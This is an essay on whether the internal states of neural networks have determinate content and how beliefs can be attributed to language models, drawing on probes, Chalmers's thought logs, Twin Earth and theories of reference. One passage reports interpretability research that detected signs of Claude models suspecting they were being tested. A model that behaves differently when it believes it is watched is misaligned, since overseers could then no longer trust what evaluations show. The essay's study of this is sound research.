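# Whether the internal states of neural networks have determinate content, and how beliefs can be attributed to AI systems

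## Content, belief and the internal states of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Between input and output it produces long lists of numbers, called its internal states. Researchers commonly describe these states as being about things, such as a city, the position of a piece on a board, or whether a sentence is true. A state's *content* is what it represents to be the case. Philosophers have argued for decades over what gives a brain state its content and whether that content is ever fully definite, and much of the argument also applies to neural networks.

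Consider a simple case. A user gives a model the statement "The city of Paris is in France", asks whether it is true or false, and gets the correct answer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes prompts of this kind, along with a way of looking inside the model while it processes them. The researchers record the numbers at one layer of the network for the last piece of the text. They then train a *probe*, a small classifier, to separate the recordings that come from true statements from those that come from false ones. Their probe amounts to the formula

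$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w\cdot(h-\mu)}}$$

where $h$ is the recorded list of numbers, $\mu$ is the average recording, and $w$ is a direction that the probe learns from 70% of the statements. The other 30% serve as the test. A value of $\hat{p}$ near 1 counts as "true".

Probes like this are often accurate. One by Bürger and colleagues, using the twelfth layer of the small open model Llama-3-8B, reached 94% accuracy on a test set of clear truths and falsehoods, according to Keller and Eisenmann's survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). *DePass* (2025) reports accuracies that often exceed 90% in the middle and late layers of Llama and Qwen models.

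The claim that the pattern of numbers means that Paris is in France needs an argument, and so does the claim that the model believes it. The pattern correlates with the truth of the statement, but it may correlate equally well with the model's being about to answer TRUE, or with the statement's being the sort of thing found in reference works. A high test score cannot distinguish between these possibilities as long as they coincide in the data. Some probes are trained to predict something other than the truth of a statement. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes on activations recorded before the model had generated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. That is a property of the model's own performance, and a state could carry information about it without representing anything about France.

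### Propositions, attitudes and vehicles

The content of a state determines the conditions under which the state is true. Philosophers often make this precise by identifying a content with a *proposition*, and a proposition with a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. If $W$ is the set of all worlds, a proposition $p$ is a subset of $W$, and $p$ is true at a world $w$ if and only if $w \in p$. The proposition that Paris is in France contains every world in which Paris is in France, including those in which nobody built the Eiffel Tower. Logical relations then become relations between sets. "Not $p$" is the set of worlds in $W$ that are not in $p$, and $p$ entails $q$ when every world in $p$ is also in $q$.

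Defining propositions as sets of possible worlds makes 2+2=4 and "317 is prime" the same proposition, because both are true at every world, though a person could easily know the first and not the second. The rival view keeps them apart by treating propositions as structures composed of concepts. The philosopher David Chalmers presents that view as a standard one in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but he also allows for sets of worlds, because some representations do not look like sentences. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings has no subject and predicate, yet it can be right or wrong about where things are. A list of several thousand activation values is at least as unlike a sentence, which is a good reason to start from sets of worlds here.

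A *propositional attitude* is a relation that a system bears to a proposition. Belief and desire are the standard examples. *Credence* is degree of belief, so someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain today has credence 0.25 that it will rain. A person can also suppose that it is raining, to work out what would follow, without believing it.

The thing that carries a content is its *vehicle*. In a network the vehicle might be a single unit, or a direction in the space of activations, such as the $w$ in the formula above. Vehicles have sizes and positions and cause other things to happen in the network, whereas contents are true or false. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use the word "feature" for both. For example, "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" in one of Anthropic's Claude models sometimes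 means a direction in activation space and sometimes the bridge. Keeping the two apart separates the question of which contents a model has learned to represent from the question of which parts of the network carry them. It also clarifies the Paris case. A truth probe uses a single direction for all the statements it sorts, so that direction could at most mark a statement as true. Some other part of the model's state has to represent which statement is at issue.

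### Weights, activations and tokens

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into *tokens*, short character strings that each have a number. Keller and Eisenmann's example is "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". These pieces need not mean anything alone. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where they pick up information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both animals and sports, then lose the animal traces if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

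Two kinds of number do the work. The *weights* (or parameters) are what training adjusts, billions of them in a large model, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The *activations* are the values the network computes for a particular text. In symbols, the activations at layer $\ell$ are a function of both:

$$h_\ell = f_\ell(\theta;\, x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

with $\theta$ for the weights and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the tokens so far. Thousands of runs can go on at once with the same $\theta$ and different texts. Each run is an *instance* of the model. Short of a researcher overwriting activations directly, anyone who wants to change what happens inside the model has to change either the weights or the text, and the text includes the *system prompt*, the instructions that a company places ahead of the user's first message.

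A language model is first trained to predict the next token across enormous amounts of text. *Fine-tuning* then trains the same weights further on a narrower aim, such as following instructions or producing the kind of response that human raters preferred. Fine-tuning can therefore leave a lasting change in how a model treats some subject, whereas a system prompt affects only the runs that contain it.

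### Standing beliefs and active judgments

People still believe things when they are not thinking about them. Chalmers, for example, believes that Paris is the capital of France even while he is asleep. Philosophers call such attitudes dispositional, or *standing*, and contrast them with occurrent, or *active*, ones, such as the judgment someone makes when they work out that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks, where weights would encode a system's standing attitudes and activations would encode its active ones.

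There is some evidence for the picture. In an experiment that Chalmers discusses, Meng and colleagues located the activations in a middle layer of the model GPT-J that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can then alter that layer's weights so that the model answers "Rome", and the edited model also tells people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. The edit thus changes answers to related questions, as a change in a standing belief should. But it often doesn't work in reverse. Given "Rome has a tower called", the model does not supply "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome could presumably complete that sentence, so whatever the edit changed is patchier than an ordinary belief.

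Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) provide a second kind of case in *Activation Oracles*. They trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. Some of the target models had been fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word was not in the prompt, so any trace of it in the activations had to come from the weights. The oracles recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that uses a model's internals. This rate is low, but it is enough to show that something stored in the weights can become active and readable.

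Chalmers's mapping is a first approximation, and it does not obviously cover information that a model gets from a conversation. If a user pastes in a memo with an office's new address, the model can use the address for the rest of the conversation. The address is not in the weights, and it is implausible that the model actively judges where the office is at every later token. The model seems to have a standing belief that belongs to one instance and depends on the text of the conversation.

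### Three separate questions

The pattern that the probe picks out for "The city of Paris is in France" raises three separate questions. The first is what *fixes* its content, that is, which facts make it represent this and not something else. The relevant facts might concern what causes the pattern, what the rest of the network does with it, or the surroundings in which the network learned. Content that depends partly on surroundings is *wide*, and content that the system's internal properties settle alone is *narrow*. The second question is whether those facts determine *exactly one* content. The third is whether the state is a *belief*.

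An answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. On one theory, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it reliably correlates with. This is a clear account of what fixes content, but it gives states far too many contents. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, illustrate this with cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a bit of texture, so on this theory it represents all three. The theory also has trouble with error, since a state that correlates with the wrong thing simply represents that thing.

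A state can have definite content without being a belief. Chalmers accepts that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees, but few people would say that it believes anything. A supposition can also have exactly the same content as a belief without being one. Williams and colleagues use separate headings to discuss what fixes a representation's content and whether current models have the cognitive states that lying would require.

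Reports of experiments are often less careful. *LUMOS* (2026) trains probes to separate correct from incorrect answers and treats the average score on correct answers as a measure of the knowledge a model retains. Keller and Eisenmann conclude from the truth probes that a model that gives a wrong answer may still have determined the truth several layers earlier. They may be right, but their argument is incomplete, because a probe shows only that an outside classifier can extract the information. As Baker and colleagues point out, a state can hold information in a convenient format without the system ever using it, and it would be odd to say a model knows something that has no effect on what it does.

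### Goals, beliefs and the thought log

Chalmers argues that predicting a system's output from its weights and the text, which some engineers may consider sufficient, would not tell anyone *why* the system acted. He adds that for safety, the system's attitude matters as much as the content. A system that represents a war may believe that the war has broken out, or may have the war as its goal. A system that represents members of some group as often failing to get loans may be describing a pattern of discrimination or aiming to produce one. A list of active concepts is even less informative, because *kill* and *humans* are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans".

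David Chalmers proposes *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining an AI system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of its attitudes to propositions. The idea comes from a problem David Lewis posed in 1974 about an imaginary man called Karl. Lewis asked how to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean from all the facts about him as a physical system. Chalmers starts instead from computational facts, including weights, activations and history, along with relevant facts about the environment. As a concrete challenge, he proposes building a *thought log*, a program that takes in these facts and lists the system's attitudes as they change. His short example, for a chess program, lists the goal of winning the game, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the action.

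A complete log is impossible because anyone who believes $p$ arguably has a standing belief in "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$, so the list would never end. Chalmers suggests logging only active attitudes, or the most significant ones. For those who doubt that AI systems have minds, he offers *generalized* attitudes, which do not require a mind, so even the thermostat has a goal. The programme can then go ahead, but a log entry alone would not show that the system has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

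In early 2025 no available method came close. Probing requires training a separate classifier on labelled examples for each proposition, and Chalmers saw no clear way to extend it from beliefs to goals. Chains of thought, the reasoning text some models write before answering, are already in sentences, but they can misstate what led to the answer. Newer techniques are more open-ended. The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues can be asked any question in English, although *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts.

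Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, set aside the question of whether activations have determinate content. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher the description scores. The descriptions read much like a log of the model's thoughts, but they sometimes include details that were never in the text the model was processing. The researchers also note that the scoring does not require a description's meaning to be related to what the activation encodes.

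### Indeterminacy and ignorance

The content of an internal state is *determinate* when the facts settle what the state represents, whether or not anyone has found out. Suppose two engineers disagree about the Paris pattern. One thinks it represents that Paris is in France, and the other thinks it represents that most written sources would affirm that Paris is in France. If an experiment would decide between them but nobody has run it, for instance one using falsehoods that most sources repeat, the engineers are *ignorant* of the content, and more work may help. If both readings would still fit equally well after the engineers had learned every fact about the weights, the activations, the training and the environment, the content is *indeterminate*, because no fact makes one reading correct rather than the other.

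When we can't tell what a brain state represents, we can always blame missing data, but that excuse is weaker for neural networks because researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of what the system computes. Even so, interpretability researchers generally write as if the problem were ignorance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to look for signs that Claude models suspected they were being tested, and they describe the model's underlying beliefs as "unobservable", which presupposes that there is something to observe. They could check whether the signs appeared where one would expect. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, reports that the signs appeared on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1% of the ordinary conversations that the company examined. This is decent evidence that something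 in the activations responds to tests, but it does not settle whether the content is *I am being tested* or *someone made this scenario up*. A published explanation that speaks of a "constructed scenario" is compatible with both.

A model may affirm a statement under one wording and deny it under another. Chalmers interprets such a model as making different judgments at different times and having no stable belief on the matter. Each of those judgments could still have a determinate content, so instability is different from indeterminacy of content.

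Indeterminate attitudes would be a bigger problem for thought logging than unknown ones. A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), draws on an argument from W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may make equally good sense of everything an agent does, even if the interpreter assumes that the agent is rational. The evidence then doesn't single out one set. The abstract infers that there may be no unique sequence of attitudes to recover, so any log would partly reflect its designer's choices.

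The inference from insufficient evidence to indeterminacy depends on *interpretivism*, the view that an agent's attitudes are whatever the best interpretation assigns, with no further fact behind it. Without that premise, insufficient evidence normally shows only ignorance. The abstract accepts this and concludes that one must either give up interpretivism or find constraints strict enough to single out one interpretation. Lewis's version of the problem already allows more constraints than Davidson's, since Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, while Lewis's may look inside the agent. Someone who thinks that causal links or training history fix content can agree that interpreters will often be unable to choose, and still hold that the log has one correct version.

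## Wide content: how meaning depends on the environment

Two systems could be identical inside and still have thoughts about different things, because their surroundings differ. Philosophers who accept this are *externalists*, and those who think that internal facts settle all content are *internalists*. Externalism is the more popular view, largely because of two thought experiments from the 1970s. Hilary Putnam imagined a difference in the natural world, and Tyler Burge imagined a difference in how other people use words.

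### Twin Earth

In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth molecule for molecule with one exception. The clear liquid in its rivers and rain is not H₂O but a substance with a different structure, XYZ. The year is 1750, and nobody on either planet knows the chemistry of the local liquid. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, and both of them say "Water is wet". The argument then runs:

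1. Oscar and Twin Oscar are the same in every internal respect.
2. Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, and Twin Oscar's refers to XYZ.
3. The meaning of a word settles what it refers to.
4. So the two words differ in meaning, and nothing internal to the speakers settles what they mean.

Putnam defends the claim about reference by arguing that people in 1750 already used "water" for a natural kind. They meant whatever had the same hidden structure as the stuff around them, although they didn't know what that structure was. His conclusion was about words, but Burge and Colin McGinn soon extended it to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet, but Twin Oscar has no beliefs about water because he has never come across any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that Twin Oscar can't be an exact duplicate of Oscar, because human bodies are mostly water.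 Putnam's other examples, such as swapping aluminium and molybdenum, avoid this problem.

Some critics reject the second premise. Eddy Zemach doubted that anyone pointing at the local liquid in 1750 would have singled out one chemical kind, in which case the twins may mean the same thing. Gabriel Segal instead resists extending the argument to thoughts. Phlogiston does not exist, so no sample of it could have given content to people's thoughts about it, yet the concept still shaped what they inferred and did. Segal suspects that "water" thoughts work the same way and that the twins therefore think alike. Tim Crane is also an internalist about such cases. But the phlogiston example shows only that a concept can have content without a real kind. Where a real kind exists, the content could still depend on it, just as a map of Malta is about a real island even though other maps show invented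 ones.

### Arthritis

Burge's patient has many true beliefs about arthritis and one false belief, that he has it in his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and physical history, in a community where people use "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments generally.

1. The patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, although he only partly understands what arthritis is.
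2. In the other community he would be the same in every internal respect.
3. There his belief would be about the wider class of ailments, and it could be true.
4. So what he believes depends partly on how the people around him use a word.

This example doesn't depend on hidden structure, and Burge gives similar ones about sofas and contracts. Segal and Crane reject the first premise. Segal thinks that someone who expects to find arthritis in a thigh lacks the concept of arthritis and has a concept of his own, for which English has no word. Crane adds that the patient has the same beliefs in both communities because he would be disposed to behave identically in both.

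Burge replies that speakers take on responsibility for their community's conventions, even those they understand badly. This fits the case of the patient who accepts his doctor's correction. He changes his mind about his thigh, which makes sense only if he and the doctor were talking about the same disease. Burge concedes that the patient also has some other content that captures his own understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* argues that this leaves little reason to insist that he has the arthritis belief as well. It also reports that experimental philosophers who tested such thought experiments found that people's intuitions differ, which is a problem for arguments that rest on those intuitions.

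Both cases carry over to language models. Suppose a developer on each planet trains a network only on English text from before 1750, and the two sets of text are identical. If the starting weights and training procedure are identical too, the finished weights will also be identical. A list of weights contains no water, so this version avoids the flaw in Putnam's example. By his reasoning, if the Earth model's word "water" refers to anything, it refers to H₂O, and its twin's word refers to XYZ.

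A parallel to Burge's case would be a model trained on a few documents that mention arthritis without saying that it affects only joints. Either community could have written them, and whether the model's "arthritis in the thigh" is a mistake would depend on which one did. Segal's reply is more convincing here than it is for the patient, unless the model would also accept correction. According to Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Patrick Butlin holds that a chatbot can share human concepts only if it is disposed to accept such correction, excluding something from a concept when it learns that experts do.

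### Can a word inherit its reference?

A model trained only on text has had no direct contact with water or anything else its words seem to describe, so one may well doubt that those words refer to anything. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" make a similar argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that their argument assumes an externalist view of meaning. If a word's meaning consisted in its relations to other words, a model's words could have meaning without any link to the world.

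Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that reference needs a link to the environment and argue that language models may have one. In their example, ants at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

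Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of that one sentence. His only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If names referred to whoever matched the speaker's beliefs, Luke would be talking about Gödel when he repeated the sentence, and what he said would be true. Following Putnam and Saul Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke refers to Peano because his use of the name goes back, through the article and earlier speakers, to Peano himself. Luke doesn't need to be acquainted with Peano or able to tell him from Gödel.

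A model could train on the same article and produce the same sentence. The sceptic is right that the shapes of words don't determine what they refer to, but the model's training text consists of words that people have already used to refer to things. The history of those words can determine what they refer to, whether or not the model has access to it.

This conclusion depends on the model belonging to a speech community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen count the ordinary way chatbots converse as evidence that they belong, but leave the question open. They also consider whether a speaker must *intend* to refer. Luke's case shows that this can't mean intending to pick out whoever fits one's beliefs. It might mean an implicit intention to use the word as others do, which one would credit even to a small child. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to know whether models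 have such intentions. To make it more plausible that models refer, they describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to converse. Most people would presumably agree that Izzy refers to Peano. But Izzy is human and presumably has intentions, so his case shows only that sensory isolation doesn't prevent reference. Mandelkern and Linzen also accept that a model trained on text from many communities may use words with indeterminate reference, as people do on a smaller scale.

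In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), a reply to their paper in the same journal, *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag argues against what he calls naive externalism, the claim that a word's history is enough to ground its reference. He argues that an explanation of why a word refers to one thing and not another has to cite something that the other thing lacks. History can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not XYZ, because there is no XYZ on Earth. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not oxygen, because oxygen was also present whenever anyone named, pointed at or drank water.

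An externalist might answer that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply "water" only to pure H₂O. But chemists also call impure drinking water "water", and even in the laboratory what they count as water varies with the experiment. The externalist therefore has to explain which of the chemists' uses other speakers defer to. Ostertag doubts that anyone can do this without appealing to the beliefs and abilities that naive externalism was supposed to make unnecessary.

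The oxygen problem is about how "water" came to refer to H₂O, and it arises for Oscar as much as for a model. Human speakers must have solved it somehow, and a model need not solve it again if it can take over the reference they established. The more important question is then what taking over a reference requires. Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Ostertag stresses this requirement in reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the same reply, and adds that a speaker can have the intention while knowing nothing about the thing named. Ostertag accepts that models' outputs could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference, but he has doubts about both. Mandelkern and Linzen never claimed to have shown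 that models have the intention, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

### Externalism without the human conditions

A different response is to change the theory. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that externalism is the right approach to AI but that existing versions are too closely tied to human speakers. They try to abstract a more general pattern from Kripke's account of naming, with human naming as one instance.

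Cappelen and Dever's main example is an imaginary program called SmartCredit. A woman named Lucie applies for a mortgage, and the bank turns her down after SmartCredit scores her 550 out of 1,000. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 weighted connections and lets her watch the calculation. This doesn't answer her question, because with other training data the same program could have rated people's political affiliation. The designers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and training adjusted the weights to bring its outputs closer to those scores. On Cappelen and Dever's view, the number is about creditworthiness because of this causal history, and this explanation doesn't require SmartCredit to intend anything.

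Once human practice is no longer the standard, we need another way to decide which externalist theory is correct for machines. Cappelen and Dever suggest, roughly, favouring the theory that gives interpreters the most knowledge. This may seem to make content depend too much on the interpreter's needs, but it at least gives Lucie's question a definite answer.

*Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) makes the much bolder claim that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Cappelen and Dever's earlier book had set aside whether machines could have minds. The new one starts from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. It then uses connections between mental states to argue that ChatGPT also has beliefs, desires and the rest. Cappelen and Dever deny that there is any special problem about how a model's symbols connect to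 the world. They also reject the inference from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text", since a van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil and nobody concludes that it is just pigment. This is a fair reply to a bad argument, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT understands the question. They defend that observation at length, though a sceptic about reference will still dispute it.

### From the model's words to its internal states

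The words a machine produces could refer to something even if nothing inside the machine did. In a photocopy of Luke's message, the name "Peano" has the right history to refer to Peano, but no part of the photocopier represents him. Chalmers, citing Mandelkern and Linzen, suggests that language models can more easily represent the world because they arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use. But Mandelkern and Linzen's argument is about words, and showing that the activations behind the words have the same content would take a further argument.

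Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) try to supply one in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The title adapts Stevan Harnad's 1990 "symbol grounding problem" of how symbols inside a program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. Harnad compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. The same worry applies to language models, which compute with vectors. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and then cuts the cable and impersonates each of them to the other. Its messages about coconuts may make sense, although it has no idea what the signals stand for.

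Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding" such a system. Four of them tie a representation to sensory images, other words, a database, or an understanding that speakers have reached in conversation, but none of these explains how the representation connects to the thing it represents. An image of a dog, for example, is itself a representation, and someone still has to explain what makes it an image of a dog. The fifth, *referential* grounding, is whatever connects a representation to its object. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the relevant notion, although he thinks the problem remains unsolved.

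In a post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about what it refers to, possibly through a long chain of intermediaries, and training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful. Text can provide the information because the people who wrote it lived in the world they described. The clearest case of selection is fine-tuning for factual accuracy, because whether an answer counts as a success then depends on the facts. On this account, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model that takes in images may represent only patterns of pixels if its training never rewarded anything more.

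On this account, a model's words and its internal states can differ in content. The output "Peano" might refer to Peano because of the name's history, while the activations that produced it represent only that some logician's name belongs in that position. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a model trained in such an unusual way may have partly "alien" contents, which correspond to no human concept. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that describing reference as "hooking onto the world" leaves out how it takes numerical form inside the network, and treats experiments that change a model's internal states as evidence on this point.

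### Søgaard's comparison

In his paper, Anders Søgaard compares these views with their rivals. He distinguishes *inferential* semantics, which concerns relations between expressions (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), from *referential* semantics, which concerns relations between expressions and things. John Searle, along with Bender and Koller, holds that models have only syntax. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that models have inferential semantics but no reference. Søgaard's own earlier work and Ellie Pavlick's base reference on a match between a model's internal structure and the structure of the world. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Cappelen and Dever, base it on chains of communication. As Søgaard reads them, Butlin, and also Coelho Mollo and Millière, attribute reference only to chatbots that have learned from human feedback.

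Models handle text that they could not have memorised, and Søgaard thinks this rules out the view that they have only syntax, unless its defenders are just denying reference. As evidence for reference through internal structure, he cites experiments in which researchers aligned the word vectors of two languages and extracted a bilingual dictionary without any example translations. These results show that one set of representations matches another, so Søgaard calls them evidence for *weak* referential semantics, as opposed to reference to the world itself. Aligning vectors could not distinguish water from its twin, because the vectors of the two pre-1750 models would have exactly the same geometry.

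Søgaard objects to the view that only chatbots fine-tuned on human feedback can refer. Suppose that a model already performs so well that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The original and the fine-tuned version are then identical, yet only the second would understand language. If people uploaded and copied both, the internet would fill with indistinguishable models, only some of which understood language. Søgaard finds this absurd. An externalist can reply that identical systems can differ in content, as the Twin Earth thought experiment suggests. Still, it is odd for understanding to depend on a training run that changed no weights. The objection may also apply only partly to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who now tentatively say that text prediction alone may be enough in some domains, such as board games.

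Søgaard also argues that chains of communication are too easy to acquire. Two models might train on the sentence "Benny slams the door". One learns to predict "door" from "slams", the other from "Benny". Both have the same causal connection to the text, but the first seems to understand more. This is a good objection to the claim that causal history is enough for *understanding*, but it has less force against Mandelkern and Linzen, whose Luke refers to Peano while being wrong about him. Søgaard adds that training starts from random weights, so outside influences don't fully determine the finished network. An externalist who thinks the environment only partly fixes content can accept this. Søgaard's own position also combines internal and external factors, since internal structure may fix the content of colour words, while chains of communication may do more for proper names.

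### What an interpreter would need to know

If some contents are wide, examining the network alone can't determine what they are. The two pre-1750 models have the same weights and, given the same prompt, the same activations, so every probe and intervention gives the same result on both. If their states represent the local liquid, one represents H₂O and the other XYZ. An interpreter who knew everything about the computation would still not know which was which. The content would still be determinate, because the facts about the two planets settle it. *Going Whole Hog* goes further and denies that mechanistic interpretability can help discover a model's mental states. Externalism alone doesn't justify that denial. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, for instance, someone still has to find the state that carries the information.

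Chalmers's first way of handling wide content is to give the interpreter facts about the environment at the start, as his proposal for a thought log allows. Interpreters already do something like this. The researchers who trained a probe on "The city of Paris is in France" needed some geography to label the sentence true. An interpreter on Earth in 1750 could also write "the model judges that water is wet" without knowing any chemistry, because the interpreter's word "water" gets its reference from the same liquid as the model's. Using one's own words in this way works only where the model's contents match the interpreter's concepts, which alien contents would not.

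Chalmers points out that the relevant facts may be unknown, as the structure of water was in 1750, and that it is unclear in advance how to specify the environment. For SmartCredit, the old cases and the assessors' scores seem to matter most. For a chatbot's use of "Peano", the relevant facts might include the training documents, their authors, the people who rated the model's answers, and the user who has just brought up the name. Which of these belong in the description of the environment depends on what fixes the content of a learned state.

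## What fixes the content of a learned state, and whether it fixes only one

Suppose that a network's activation vector $h$ lies far along some direction $v$ whenever the network processes text about cats. Let V be the state in which $v \cdot h$ exceeds a threshold. An interpretability researcher would probably call this a cat feature. But V correlates with at least three things, namely the token "cat", talk of cats, and cats themselves. These often occur together, but not always. The token also appears in "cat-o'-nine-tails", a paragraph about a tabby may never use it, and most talk of cats occurs when no cat is present. A theory of content should explain why V represents one of these things and not the others.

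In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that the activations of language models meet the conditions of each leading theory of content. They are responding to sceptics who think that models represent nothing, and they leave open exactly what models represent. A state could meet a theory's condition for having *some* content even if several contents remained possible.

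### Information and causes

Fred Dretske started from the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. On his definition, V carries the information that X is present if and only if

$$P(X \mid V) = 1$$

given certain background conditions. Other philosophers require only that V make X more probable. Both versions are easy to apply to a direction in activation space, and a probe's high score is evidence for the weaker one.

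This definition has difficulty accounting for mistakes. Suppose V occurs in 100 of the passages that a network reads, of which 95 concern cats and 5 concern foxes. The probability of cats given V is 0.95, but the probability of cats or foxes is 1. So V carries the information that the passage concerns a cat or a fox, and the five fox passages aren't mistakes. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a horse that, in poor light, triggers the state that dogs normally trigger. Correlation alone doesn't explain why the state represents a dog rather than a dog-or-horse-in-poor-light. The weaker definition doesn't solve this problem, because V raises the probability of both "cat" and "cat or fox".

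Dretske answered that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so later lapses count as errors. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) finds a difficulty for his project at this step. A neural network's training has a clear end, but if V still responds to some foxes at that point, his answer favours "cat or fox" as the content, which suggests one reason to doubt it.

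Fodor proposed that a state V represents X when it is a law that Xs cause V, and anything else that causes V does so only because Xs do. Painted mules can make someone think of zebras, but only because zebras do, and zebras would still do so even if the mules fooled no one. Because the dependence runs only one way, thinking of a zebra on seeing a painted mule is a mistake, and the same may be true of the foxes.

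Fodor's condition, however, seems to make text the content of V, rather than cats. Cats affect V only through what people write about them, so if the text had no effect on V, cats would have none either. But if people had always used the same sentences for some other animal, those sentences would still produce V. The effect of cats therefore depends on the effect of the text, and not the other way round. A defender could reply that no single string of tokens is involved every time, just as no single pattern of light is involved every time someone sees a cat. But the content could still be a long list of strings, even if that answer is inelegant.

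Goldstein and Levinstein think the length of this chain is harmless, and add that causal theories need to be flexible anyway. A barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, since a fall in air pressure causes both. This is a good reply to the objection that V *can't* represent cats, but it gives no reason to think V represents cats rather than the text. The link between text and things in the world is also loose. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people often talk about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign of a coconut nearby.

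Single units would have even less determinate content than directions. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that when every unit helps represent every content, a unit's content remains "highly under-determined" even if the unit appears to correlate with a definite feature.

### What training selects

Teleosemantic theories use a state's history to choose among the things it correlates with. Roughly, V represents X when V exists because states like it led to success by carrying information about X or helping the system respond to X. A heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping, because hearts evolved to pump. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating cats even if it sometimes fails to do so.

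The standard example is a toad or frog that snaps at flies. Karen Neander argues that a toad's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what the state has the function of responding to. Ruth Millikan emphasizes how the rest of the animal uses the state, which suggests that it represents food, since it helped toads only when they got fed. Both answers fit the same evolutionary history. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots but still disagree about what the response represents.

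Training gives a network a comparable history. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ followed by the token $x_{n+1}$, the usual loss in pretraining is

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

which is small when the network gave the actual next token a high probability. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this to natural selection, because changes that reduce the loss tend to persist. They concede that mutations are random and that training adjusts weights in a direction that lowers the loss, but they don't think this matters, since either process creates a difference between normal and abnormal performance. That seems right. V would then have the function of doing whatever explains why training produced and kept it.

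If V makes "purred" more likely as the next word, it lowers the loss in passages about cats and probably raises it in passages about foxes. Training kept V because of the first effect and despite the second, so on this account V's activity in the fox passages is an error.

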